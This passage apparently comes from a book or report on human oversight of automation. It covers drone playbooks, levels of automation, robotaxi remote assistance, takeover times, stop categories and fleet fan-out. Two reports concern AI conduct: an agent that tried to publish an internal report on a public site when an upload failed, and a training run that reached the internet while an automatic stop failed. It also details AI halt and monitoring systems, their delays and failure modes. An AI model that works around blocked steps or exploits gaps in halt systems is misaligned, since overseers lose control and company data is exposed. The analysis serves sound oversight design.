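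*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a screen designed to help fighter pilots who supervise drones choose among plans. When a missile site appears near the target, the screen shows the current plan's falling chance of success beside two alternatives, with the risks and timing of each. Pilots helped develop the screen but have not yet evaluated it. Like the diversion aids described earlier, it can compare only what its planning software models.

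### Calling a play

Giving detailed instructions to several machines can take longer than an emergency allows. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes an interface modelled on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a named play, and the players already know most of what it involves. To work this way with machines, the interface needs a shared task model, which breaks each named task into smaller ones in a form that both the operator and the software can use.

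Christopher Miller describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft. It works like this:

1. The operator picks a play, such as "airfield denial". The software already knows that this includes flying in, attacking and flying out.
2. The operator supplies four details: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator can specify more, such as which aircraft to use or whether they fly in formation, or can leave this to the software.
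4. The software completes the plan, or reports that it can't, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections, but this prototype did its planning before take-off. Redirecting an aircraft in flight is harder because the software must drop steps that no longer apply and keep checking whether the plan can still succeed.

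*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple playbook in a capture-the-flag game with up to eight simulated robots a side. With the playbook, people won more often and finished faster against an opponent who switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In another experiment, people did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though their workload was slightly higher. In a third, flexible interfaces helped people who controlled four robots but not those who controlled eight, perhaps because choosing how to give a command takes effort and people with eight robots had no time for it.

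A playbook also contains only the plays that someone thought of. People who rely on plays might lose practice at manual control, or use a familiar play in a situation it doesn't fit. Researchers tested this in a simulator where each participant supervised three drones. During the test, an event occurred that no play suited, so participants had to use manual control. Those who had the most powerful plays as well as manual control responded fastest, perhaps because the plays left them more attention for the event. This is encouraging, but the participants only had to notice that no play fitted and switch to a control they had recently learned. An operator who has called plays for a year and rarely flown by hand might do worse.

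A "go around" play would save time in dealing with the smoke if the operator could attach a hand-drawn area to it, but it would be useless if it accepted only obstacles the drone had detected itself.

### The dispute over levels of automation

Designers have long used scales to describe how people and machines divide work. The best-known one, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

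No single level on this scale describes the search drone. It steadies itself in gusts without asking anyone, which is level 10. It flies its chosen route unless the operator objects in time, which is level 6. Recognising smoke is entirely up to the operator, which is level 1. Later scales rate functions such as analysis and action separately, which solves part of the problem. But a designer who knows that route planning is at level 6 still doesn't know what the operator must see to object.

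Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, include the usefulness of such levels among their myths. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and others developed an alternative called coactive design, which asks who depends on whom at each step. The designer lists what each step requires and rates whether each party can do it alone, can do it unreliably, can only contribute, or can't do it at all. The designer then works out what each party needs to observe, predict and direct in order to help the other. For the smoke, the result might look like this:

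| Step | Drone | Operator | What the interface needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise smoke | Unreliable, mistakes it for fog | Can do it from video | Live video, and an alert when visibility drops |
| Judge where it will spread | Can only contribute wind readings | Can do it with the fire service's advice | Wind on the map, and an area the operator can redraw |
| Plan a way around | Can do it alone | Can improve it with local knowledge | The new route, shown before the drone turns |
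| Stay stable in hot, rising air | Can do it alone, up to a limit | Can't help fast enough | A warning as the drone nears its limit |

The table also shows weak points that a level number would not. For example, if the video link fails, nobody can reliably recognise smoke, so the team needs another source, such as a call from the fire service.

There is little comparative evidence for coactive design. Johnson's team used it in the simulated round of a US government robotics contest in 2013 and came first, but that win may have been due to the team's skill rather than the method. The method also starts from a list of steps, and an unforeseen event may require a step that isn't on the list. Coactive design probably still helps in such cases, because giving the operator several ways to assist with the known steps may also cover some of the unknown ones.

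The best defence of levels-of-automation scales is that they help predict human performance. Christopher Wickens examined what levels of automation imply for human behaviour in *Human-automation interaction research* (2013). He, Linda Onnasch and others later combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. Their performance suffered most once the automation moved from supplying information to choosing actions. Designers can consider this risk before they design any screens. The scales also give researchers and regulators a common vocabulary.

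The prediction may not hold everywhere, since Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the same trade-off when they studied operators in a realistic nuclear simulator. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, they also point to an old weakness in methods for dividing work between people and machines. These methods need large amounts of human performance data that match the conditions of each new design. Such data cannot exist for an unforeseen event. The same objection applies to coactive design, since someone has to judge whether the drone is "unreliable" at recognising smoke. But a wrong entry in that table affects one step, and a colleague can see and dispute it.

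Supporters of delegation offer a compromise on levels of automation. Miller and Parasuraman redefine a level as a pattern of roles and authorisations, and *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, by Miller, treats it as a label for a range of similar relationships between person and machine. Under these definitions, a level is a reasonable way to summarise a finished design but a poor place to start designing.

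### Who can move a stopped robotaxi

Robotaxi companies have mostly settled on remote assistance, a kind of delegation. A remote worker approves the car's plan or suggests another, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance.

The difference matters most when a car has stopped and its software can't find a way forward. In letters to Senator Edward J. Markey in early 2026, seven companies described what their staff can do in that situation. The delays below come from those letters and from follow-up answers that his office published.

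| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Only by prompting it to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
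| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Not given |

Karen Steakley of Tesla wrote that remote staff can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination or reboot its systems. If everything else fails, they can take direct control, starting at 2 mph or less. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for getting a stopped car from a lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move a short distance at fixed steering angles. Ryan McNamara of Waymo wrote that, as of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

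Delay affects remote driving and remote assistance differently. A remote driver sees a delayed picture, and the driver's commands then take time to reach the car. With Motional's figures, the round trip would take 380 milliseconds, not counting the driver's reaction time. A car travels 1.7 metres in that time at 10 mph but only about 0.3 metres at 2 mph, which is a good reason for a low speed limit. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Assistance should tolerate more delay, because the car checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment. Tesla, the company whose staff can drive cars remotely, unfortunately gave no figure for its delay.

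### A machine that can refuse advice

A car's ability to reject remote advice protects passengers from a remote worker who is mistaken, malicious or working from outdated information. Gerardo Interiano of Aurora points out that if nobody can drive the truck remotely, an intruder can't either. But the car may also reject correct advice. Samuel Wempe of Motional wrote that if the software detects a risk, such as an object in the planned path, the car will not proceed regardless of the advice. If the software mistakes steam from a manhole for an object, the car will refuse to move even though a remote worker can see that it is steam. A car tends to request help when it has trouble interpreting a scene, and the same trouble may affect its assessment of the advice.

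Imagine 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them unsafe, and a safety check that rejects 90% of the unsafe ones:

| Hypothetical conditions | Safe suggestions the car rejects | Unsafe suggestions it rejects | Share of refusals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary street | 1%, or about 10 | 18 | 65% |
| Street full of steam | 40%, or 392 | 18 | 4% |

Even in the steam, the check is worth having if a needless refusal is less than about 1/22 as bad as an unsafe manoeuvre, because it causes about 22 needless refusals for each unsafe manoeuvre it prevents. That condition is almost certainly met when the car is waiting at the kerb, but it may not be when the car is blocking a fire engine or standing on a railway crossing.

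Companies resolve the deadlock differently. If remote advice doesn't work, Motional leaves the car stopped and may send someone to it, which is safe in most places but slow. Tesla's direct control is faster, but a car moving at 10 mph can still injure a pedestrian. The remote worker also needs the software to grant access, and Tesla requires a check of the vehicle's health before the car accepts any command. A car with a serious fault could therefore be impossible to move remotely.

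It would help if the remote worker could disagree more narrowly, overruling one of the car's conclusions while leaving the rest of the safety check in place. If the car reported "solid object 3 metres ahead", the worker could reply "that is steam", and the car could creep forward while still braking for anything else. This also carries a risk, because someone could be standing in the steam. The Austin school bus case shows what can happen when a car acts on a wrong answer. Who should have the final say depends on the question, because the car usually has better evidence about how far away an object is, and the person about what it is.

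### Steering a software agent

Users also have to decide how much to specify to software agents, which is complicated because some of the agents' actions, such as sending a payment, take effect almost at once. *Magentic-UI* (2025), by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a research prototype that combines several kinds of command. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit before accepting. During the task, the user can pause the agent, take over its web browser and hand it back.

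The prototype also requires approval before risky actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling never does. The effect of a click depends on the button, so the prototype uses a language model to decide whether each click needs approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent on 162 research questions, with a second language model simulating the user. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had a human-written plan for each task, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of them. Part of the gain came from the simulated user answering the question itself when the agent produced no answer, which happened in 18% of the tasks. Few real users would have a solution plan, but the result suggests that a little information at the right moment can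 greatly improve the agent's performance.

In a study, 12 participants found it harder to redirect an agent during a task than to agree on a plan with it beforehand. They often edited plans before the start, and many found that the agent followed them faithfully. Changes during the task had mixed success, and one participant complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". By Christopher Miller's standard, an agent that cannot make a change should at least report this. Participants also wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action, and a way to correct an earlier step and rerun the task from there. Being able to rerun the task would especially help people who look away and come back to find a mistake.

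Larger studies show how people supervise agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked before each action, but users could turn this off.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
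| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The increase in both figures suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. The increase might also reflect which users stay long enough to become experienced. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 5% changed the requirements. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These counts don't show whether the interruptions came in time, or how many mistakes passed unnoticed.

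Evidence published in August 2026 made the case against having users approve every step much stronger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as operators stop responding to frequent false alarms. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

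The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, the gap is too large for these reservations to justify step-by-step approval. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a comment on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval doesn't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He prefers to run agents where they can't access data or tools that could cause harm.

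Given the two rejection rates, people's attention is probably more useful on plans than on single commands. But a plan can't cover what the agent does when a step fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which the automated check blocked. A user who had carefully read and approved the original plan might still not have expected this. A standing constraint, such as "never send this outside the company", applies to workarounds as well as to the plan. Anthropic lets users add such rules, and the check enforces them even if someone later requests the action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. These requests come when something unusual is happening, so the user has more reason to read them.

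## Halting a system and taking over from it

When an automated check blocks one action, the agent can carry on with the rest of its task. Sometimes the operator instead needs to stop the whole system or do its job by hand. Machines can stop in different ways, some of which are dangerous at the wrong moment.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out in plain terms. Imagine a heavy steel roller in a paper mill that would turn for 30 seconds if nothing braked it:

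| Category | What the command does | What the roller does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | Coasts for 30 seconds |
| 1 | Stops the machine under control, then cuts the power | Brakes in 2 seconds, then has no power |
| 2 | Stops the machine under control and leaves the power on | Brakes in 2 seconds and stays ready to move |

Cutting the power doesn't rely on the control software, but the roller can still crush a hand half a minute later. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the area while a machine coasts down. A category 1 stop shortens the danger to 2 seconds, but it needs the motor and its controller to work, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping. In the robot controller that *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about a second. This short delay also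 limits how long a faulty controller can keep the arm moving.

Category 2 suits a pause, such as when a worker clears a jam and wants the machine to hold its position. Because the power stays on, a fault or stray command could restart the machine, so the standard rules out category 2 for emergencies. According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function. The assessment matters because category 0 can itself create a hazard. For example, a crane that lifts steel plates with an electromagnet would drop its load if the magnet lost power.

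Software agents have rough equivalents. An operator can cut off an agent's access immediately, let it finish the current step first, or pause it with its access intact. The operator can't tell from a button marked "Stop" which of these will happen, so the label should describe the result, such as "Finish this file, then stop".

Restarting a system needs a separate decision from stopping it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and treats authorising a restart after a failure as part of the human's role. If a machine can restart itself, the operator may have no time to find out why it stopped.

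### Systems with no safe place to stop

A driverless car that can't continue safely is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. Despite its name, this condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash but need not minimize it, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A car that stops in a fast lane just after a bend may meet the definition and still be in great danger.

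For many systems, the nearest thing to a safe state has a time limit or a condition attached:

| System | Nearest thing to a safe state | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory robot | Standing still without power | Usually nothing |
| Airliner | Circling near an airport | Fuel running low |
| Nuclear reactor | Shut down, with cooling running | Loss of cooling, because the fuel still gives off heat |
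| Car on a fast road | Stopped on the shoulder | Another vehicle drifting off the lane |
| Software agent | The last point at which its work was complete | Someone needing the unfinished part |

In the earlier drone comparison, halting carried a fixed penalty. In practice the penalty can grow the longer a system stays stopped, and it can depend on how many systems stop together, as when robotaxis stalled during a blackout in San Francisco. An interface should therefore show how long the system can stay halted, for example "Holding, 40 minutes of fuel" rather than just "Holding".

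One advantage of software is that its designers can often create a safe stopping point. Suppose an agent is moving the bank details of 1,000 employees to a new payroll system and deletes each old record after copying it. If the operator halts it after 600, neither system can pay everyone. The agent could instead copy all 1,000 records, check them, and switch the company over in a single step. Halting the agent any time before the switch would then leave the old system complete.

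An agent that has already sent 600 emails can't undo them. The operator's best chance to stop an irreversible action like this is before it starts.

### The car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped on top of her. A twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

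| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The woman starts to cross the road against the signal |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the lane next to the robotaxi's |
| −2.9 | A car with a human driver hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | The impact throws her into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
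| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

She survived with severe injuries. The other driver hit her first and fled, but the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

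The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over after a light knock from another vehicle is sensible because it clears the lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three errors that the engineering firm Exponent found. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Each error fed a procedure that would have been reasonable if the software's picture of the situation had been correct, which fits Dekker and Woods' description of literal-minded machines.

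The car had evidence against that picture. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before losing her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. A wheel then spun because her body resisted the car's motion. Even without recognising her in the camera image, the software could have used the constraint that a person who was a few feet away at the moment of a collision must still be somewhere, which is similar to the water balance in the leaking tank. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, is unambiguous.

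Remote staff had almost no chance to help. If they connected at 5 seconds, they had 3.8 seconds before the car stopped by itself. In that time they would have had to notice the dragging on slightly delayed video, understand it, decide to halt the car and get the command through. A better screen could hardly have made up for the car moving off only a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is worth the blocked traffic. Cruise's designers may have felt pressure to clear the road instead, since San Francisco had criticised the company for cars that stopped and stayed in the street. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, telling NHTSA that after some collisions its software could try to pull over when the car should have remained stationary.

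Staying put can't be an absolute rule either, because a car may stop on a railway crossing or catch fire. But staying put is the better default after a collision with something the car can't identify. A car that waits unnecessarily usually delays traffic for a few minutes, and a remote worker can release it after looking at the scene.

The reports are limited as evidence because the investigators interviewed only available employees and contractors, and Cruise published the technical report with heavy redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports put the company in the best possible light. However, the timings above, which reflect badly on Cruise, come from recorded data.

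### What a takeover asks of a person

A halt leaves the work undone. If someone has to keep the car on the road or the aircraft in the air, the operator must take over. Suppose a driver is reading a newspaper while the car drives itself along a motorway, and it sounds an alert because road works have closed the lane ahead. The driver has to:

1. Notice the alert.
2. Look at the road and work out what the problem is.
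3. Choose whether to brake, steer or do both.
4. Put down the newspaper, and get hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
5. Brake or steer.
6. Build up a picture of the surrounding traffic, while driving.

These steps overlap, and a frightened driver may do the fifth before the second.

Endsley's work suggests why people who have been monitoring a machine are slow to take over from it. They watch less closely as they come to trust it. The automation may also remove feedback they used to rely on, such as the pull of a steering wheel in a crosswind. And when people only watch, they process information passively and take in less than they would if they had to act on it. They then need extra time to detect a problem and to work out what the system was doing.

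Lack of practice adds to the delay, as Bainbridge warned. An abrupt handover also adds to it, because the person has to take over whatever the machine was doing at that moment. The airliner with the leaking fuel tank tended to roll once the autopilot stopped holding the wheel to the right, which could easily have surprised a pilot who expected level flight. An interface can make the handover easier by showing the machine's effort before it disengages ("Holding right to stay level") and by releasing the controls gradually if there is time.

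### How long drivers take

The largest summary of takeover times comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, which makes the overall figure nearly useless as a design value. Comparisons between conditions within the same experiment are more informative:

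| Difference in conditions | Change in average takeover time, in seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Having had one's eyes closed | +1.19 |
| Having other traffic around | +0.49 |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 |
| Being able to expect the takeover | −0.54 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| Hearing or feeling the alert, compared with only seeing it | −1.41 |

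The results for closed eyes, traffic, expectation and type of alert each rest on five studies or fewer. The effect of a handheld device has better support, and the team found it with all three of its methods of analysis. The effect is partly physical. In one experiment, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the alert.

Drivers took over one second faster on a second attempt, which suggests that the other takeover times may be too short for unpractised drivers. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had just practised. Someone who has to take over once a year is, in effect, doing it for the first time each time. The averages also leave out people who never responded.

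Drivers take longer when they have longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed earlier experiments, and the four most common time limits show the pattern:

| Time available, in seconds | Average takeover time, in seconds |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 3.04 |

Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator study in which 26 drivers were asked to take over when nothing was urgent. Each driver did this both while reading a newspaper and while watching the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At the simulated 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Reading made takeover times longer and more variable.

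The 25.7 seconds shows how long a driver may choose to take, and that driver could probably have been faster in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish between being able to intervene and being motivated to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, as designers should want them to. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be the goal, and that engineers would do better to give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

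The average is also a poor guide to crash risk, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grows with the average. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, with a standard deviation of half the average. If drivers have 7 seconds to take over, about 2% will be too late. Holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the average. If every driver held one, the average would rise by less than half, but about 10% of drivers would be too late, five times as many. This is why Eriksson and Stanton want manufacturers to design for the range of drivers rather than the typical one.

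### Reacting before understanding

Nearly all these studies measure the time only until the driver's first action. This is commonly defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%, either of which a driver can do without knowing what is wrong.

A short takeover time does not mean that the driver took over safely. Suppose a car sounds its alert 7 seconds before it reaches a closed lane. One driver swerves left after 2 seconds without seeing a motorcycle there. Another brakes gently after 2 seconds, checks the mirror, and changes lanes at 5 seconds, when the motorcycle has passed. Both have a takeover time of 2 seconds. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers have no standard way to measure takeover quality, so results on it are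 difficult to combine.

Regaining an understanding of a situation can take far longer than reacting to it. The pilots in Delft needed about two minutes to identify a false airspeed reading, and no practical alert will give a driver two minutes before an obstacle. Designers can instead separate reacting from understanding. The machine, or the person acting by practised reflex, can do something that is safe in nearly every version of the situation, such as slowing down with the hazard lights on, while the person works out what is happening.

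An alert's content may matter more for operators' understanding than for their speed. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating the direction of a hazard did not make drivers take over faster, but suggested that such alerts could still improve what drivers did next. A test that measured only how quickly drivers first moved would miss this possible benefit, and designers could wrongly reject the alert.

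### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. The main quantitative support is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, described earlier, in which more automation helped with routine work but left people worse at coping when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

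A trade-off of this kind doesn't mean that less automation is better. Imagine two versions of a system:

| Hypothetical error rates | Less automation | More automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes while the automation works | 2% | 1% |
| Mistakes when the automation fails | 20% | 50% |

The version with more automation produces fewer mistakes in total as long as the automation fails in less than about 3% of cases. If a mistake during a failure does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, the limit drops to about 0.03%, or one case in 3,000. The designer needs to know the failure rate, how much harm mistakes during failures do, and how much worse people handle failures when they have more automation, which is disputed.

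Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off in their nuclear simulator and questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks carry over to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear data were not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, especially when studies can recruit only a small number of licensed operators.

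Still, there are good reasons to expect a weaker effect in a control room. Nuclear operators work in crews, train regularly for failures, and usually have minutes to respond. Laboratory participants often work alone on a task they learned that morning, and a driver reading a newspaper is in some ways worse off than either. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, drivers took about half a second longer to take over from systems that let them do other things (2.15 seconds) than from systems they had to keep watching (1.62 seconds). The model adjusted for urgency and handheld devices, but the comparison is across different experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

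The driving result also shows why the argument is hard to settle. When a car takes on more of the work, its driver is usually allowed to stop paying attention, so a study can't easily separate the effects of automation from those of inattention. If inattention causes most of the harm, a company could automate a great deal and protect its operators by giving them regular practice and a reason to stay involved. The nuclear results are consistent with inattention being the main cause, but they don't prove it.

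### Halting an AI agent

Nobody can take over from a software agent in the way a driver takes the wheel, because the agent may be doing hundreds of things a minute. The operator mainly needs to halt it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company calls the system Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

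1. A monitoring model follows the reasoning and actions of the model in the job, and flags a problem.
2. The monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay occurs in the third step because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

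Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on what the agent is doing. Here are some invented but realistic speeds:

| Activity | What happens in 35 seconds | What the halt achieves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a bad habit over ten hours of training | 0.1% of the training | Prevents nearly all of it |
| Copying data out at 100 megabytes a second | 3.5 gigabytes leave | Limits the loss |
| Deleting 1,000 files a second | 35,000 files go | Limits the loss, if backups exist |
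| Sending one payment | The payment is complete | Nothing |

Only a check before the action can help with the payment, like the one that blocks dangerous commands in Claude Code. Stopping the output may also leave some activity running. If the agent has already started a program that deletes files, that program can keep running without more output from the model, so something else has to stop it.

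The halt is also only the last part of the total response time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes and the halt takes another 35 seconds, an instant halt would shorten the total by less than 2%, while faster detection could save much more.

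A halt order also has to work when someone needs it. In September 2026, monitors flagged a training run within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Operators should rehearse halts on real jobs, and the screen should confirm that activity has stopped, because a message such as "Halt order sent" would appear even if the stop had failed.

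OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a safeguard that stops model output if the halt system itself goes down. Engineers call this failing closed, and it prevents a broken or disabled halt system from leaving the models running unchecked. It suits research jobs, which someone can restart later with some loss of work. It would be a poor choice for an agent adjusting a patient's drug pump or balancing a power grid, where suddenly losing the agent could do harm. Such an agent would need a simpler controller ready to take over.

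The program around the agent must also handle a stop correctly. Many programs automatically retry failed requests and would treat a safety stop as a temporary network error. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, tells them to stop sending further actions for the affected conversation, not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to keep the records. An operator can use those records to see which actions had finished. Without them, whoever restarts the job might pay the same invoice twice.

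### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or safety components in power and water supply. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". Under the same article, overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to decide not to use the system's output.

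The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The latest consolidated text of the Act will show which dates apply.

Because Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", a provider has to supply more than a button. It has to work out what a safe state is for its system, which for the payroll agent means redesigning the task and for a grid controller means having a substitute ready. However, Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt, and a button that takes 35 seconds to work could be fast enough for one system and too slow for another. The article also can't guarantee that the operator will know when to press the button. Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car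 within 5 seconds of the collision, but by then it had already moved from the spot where it should have stayed.

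## One team, many systems: when requests for help arrive together

A stop button or a well-worded question is useful only if an operator is free to respond. Companies that run fleets of robots, drones or cars usually assign many machines to each person, because a machine that mostly works alone would leave a dedicated operator with little to do. This works as long as the machines need help at different times.

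### How many machines one person can run

Researchers call the usual estimate fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define it as the number of robots that one user can operate at once. It depends on two times:

fan-out = 1 + (time a machine can be left alone / time it needs attention)

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 9 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 1 minute. The fan-out is 1 + 9/1 = 10. While the first robot works alone, the operator can help nine others for a minute each, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

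Ten robots would keep the warehouse operator busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seven robots would bring the operator to that limit.

The formula also leaves out waiting. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list what has to be true for it to hold: requests arrive one at a time and get an immediate response, the operator is never idle while a machine needs help, and the operator always turns to the right machine. None of this is realistic, so Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time:

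fan-out = 1 + time left alone / (time needing attention + waiting time)

If each warehouse robot waits 2 minutes for help, the fan-out drops from 10 to 1 + 9/(1 + 2) = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell studied the sources of waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Queues, in which one drone waited while the operator dealt with another, averaged 35 seconds. Drones spent far longer, 264 seconds on average, needing help without the operator noticing. Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. Even with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, the reduction was 36%.

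One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in fixing the future schedule that they lost track of drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but a tool meant to prevent overload can become another demand on attention.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also distinguishes between how long a robot can be left alone and how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who expects the warehouse robot to need help after 5 minutes will check it too early and have time for only six robots, while one who expects it to last 15 minutes will leave it stuck for 6 minutes. In the study's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

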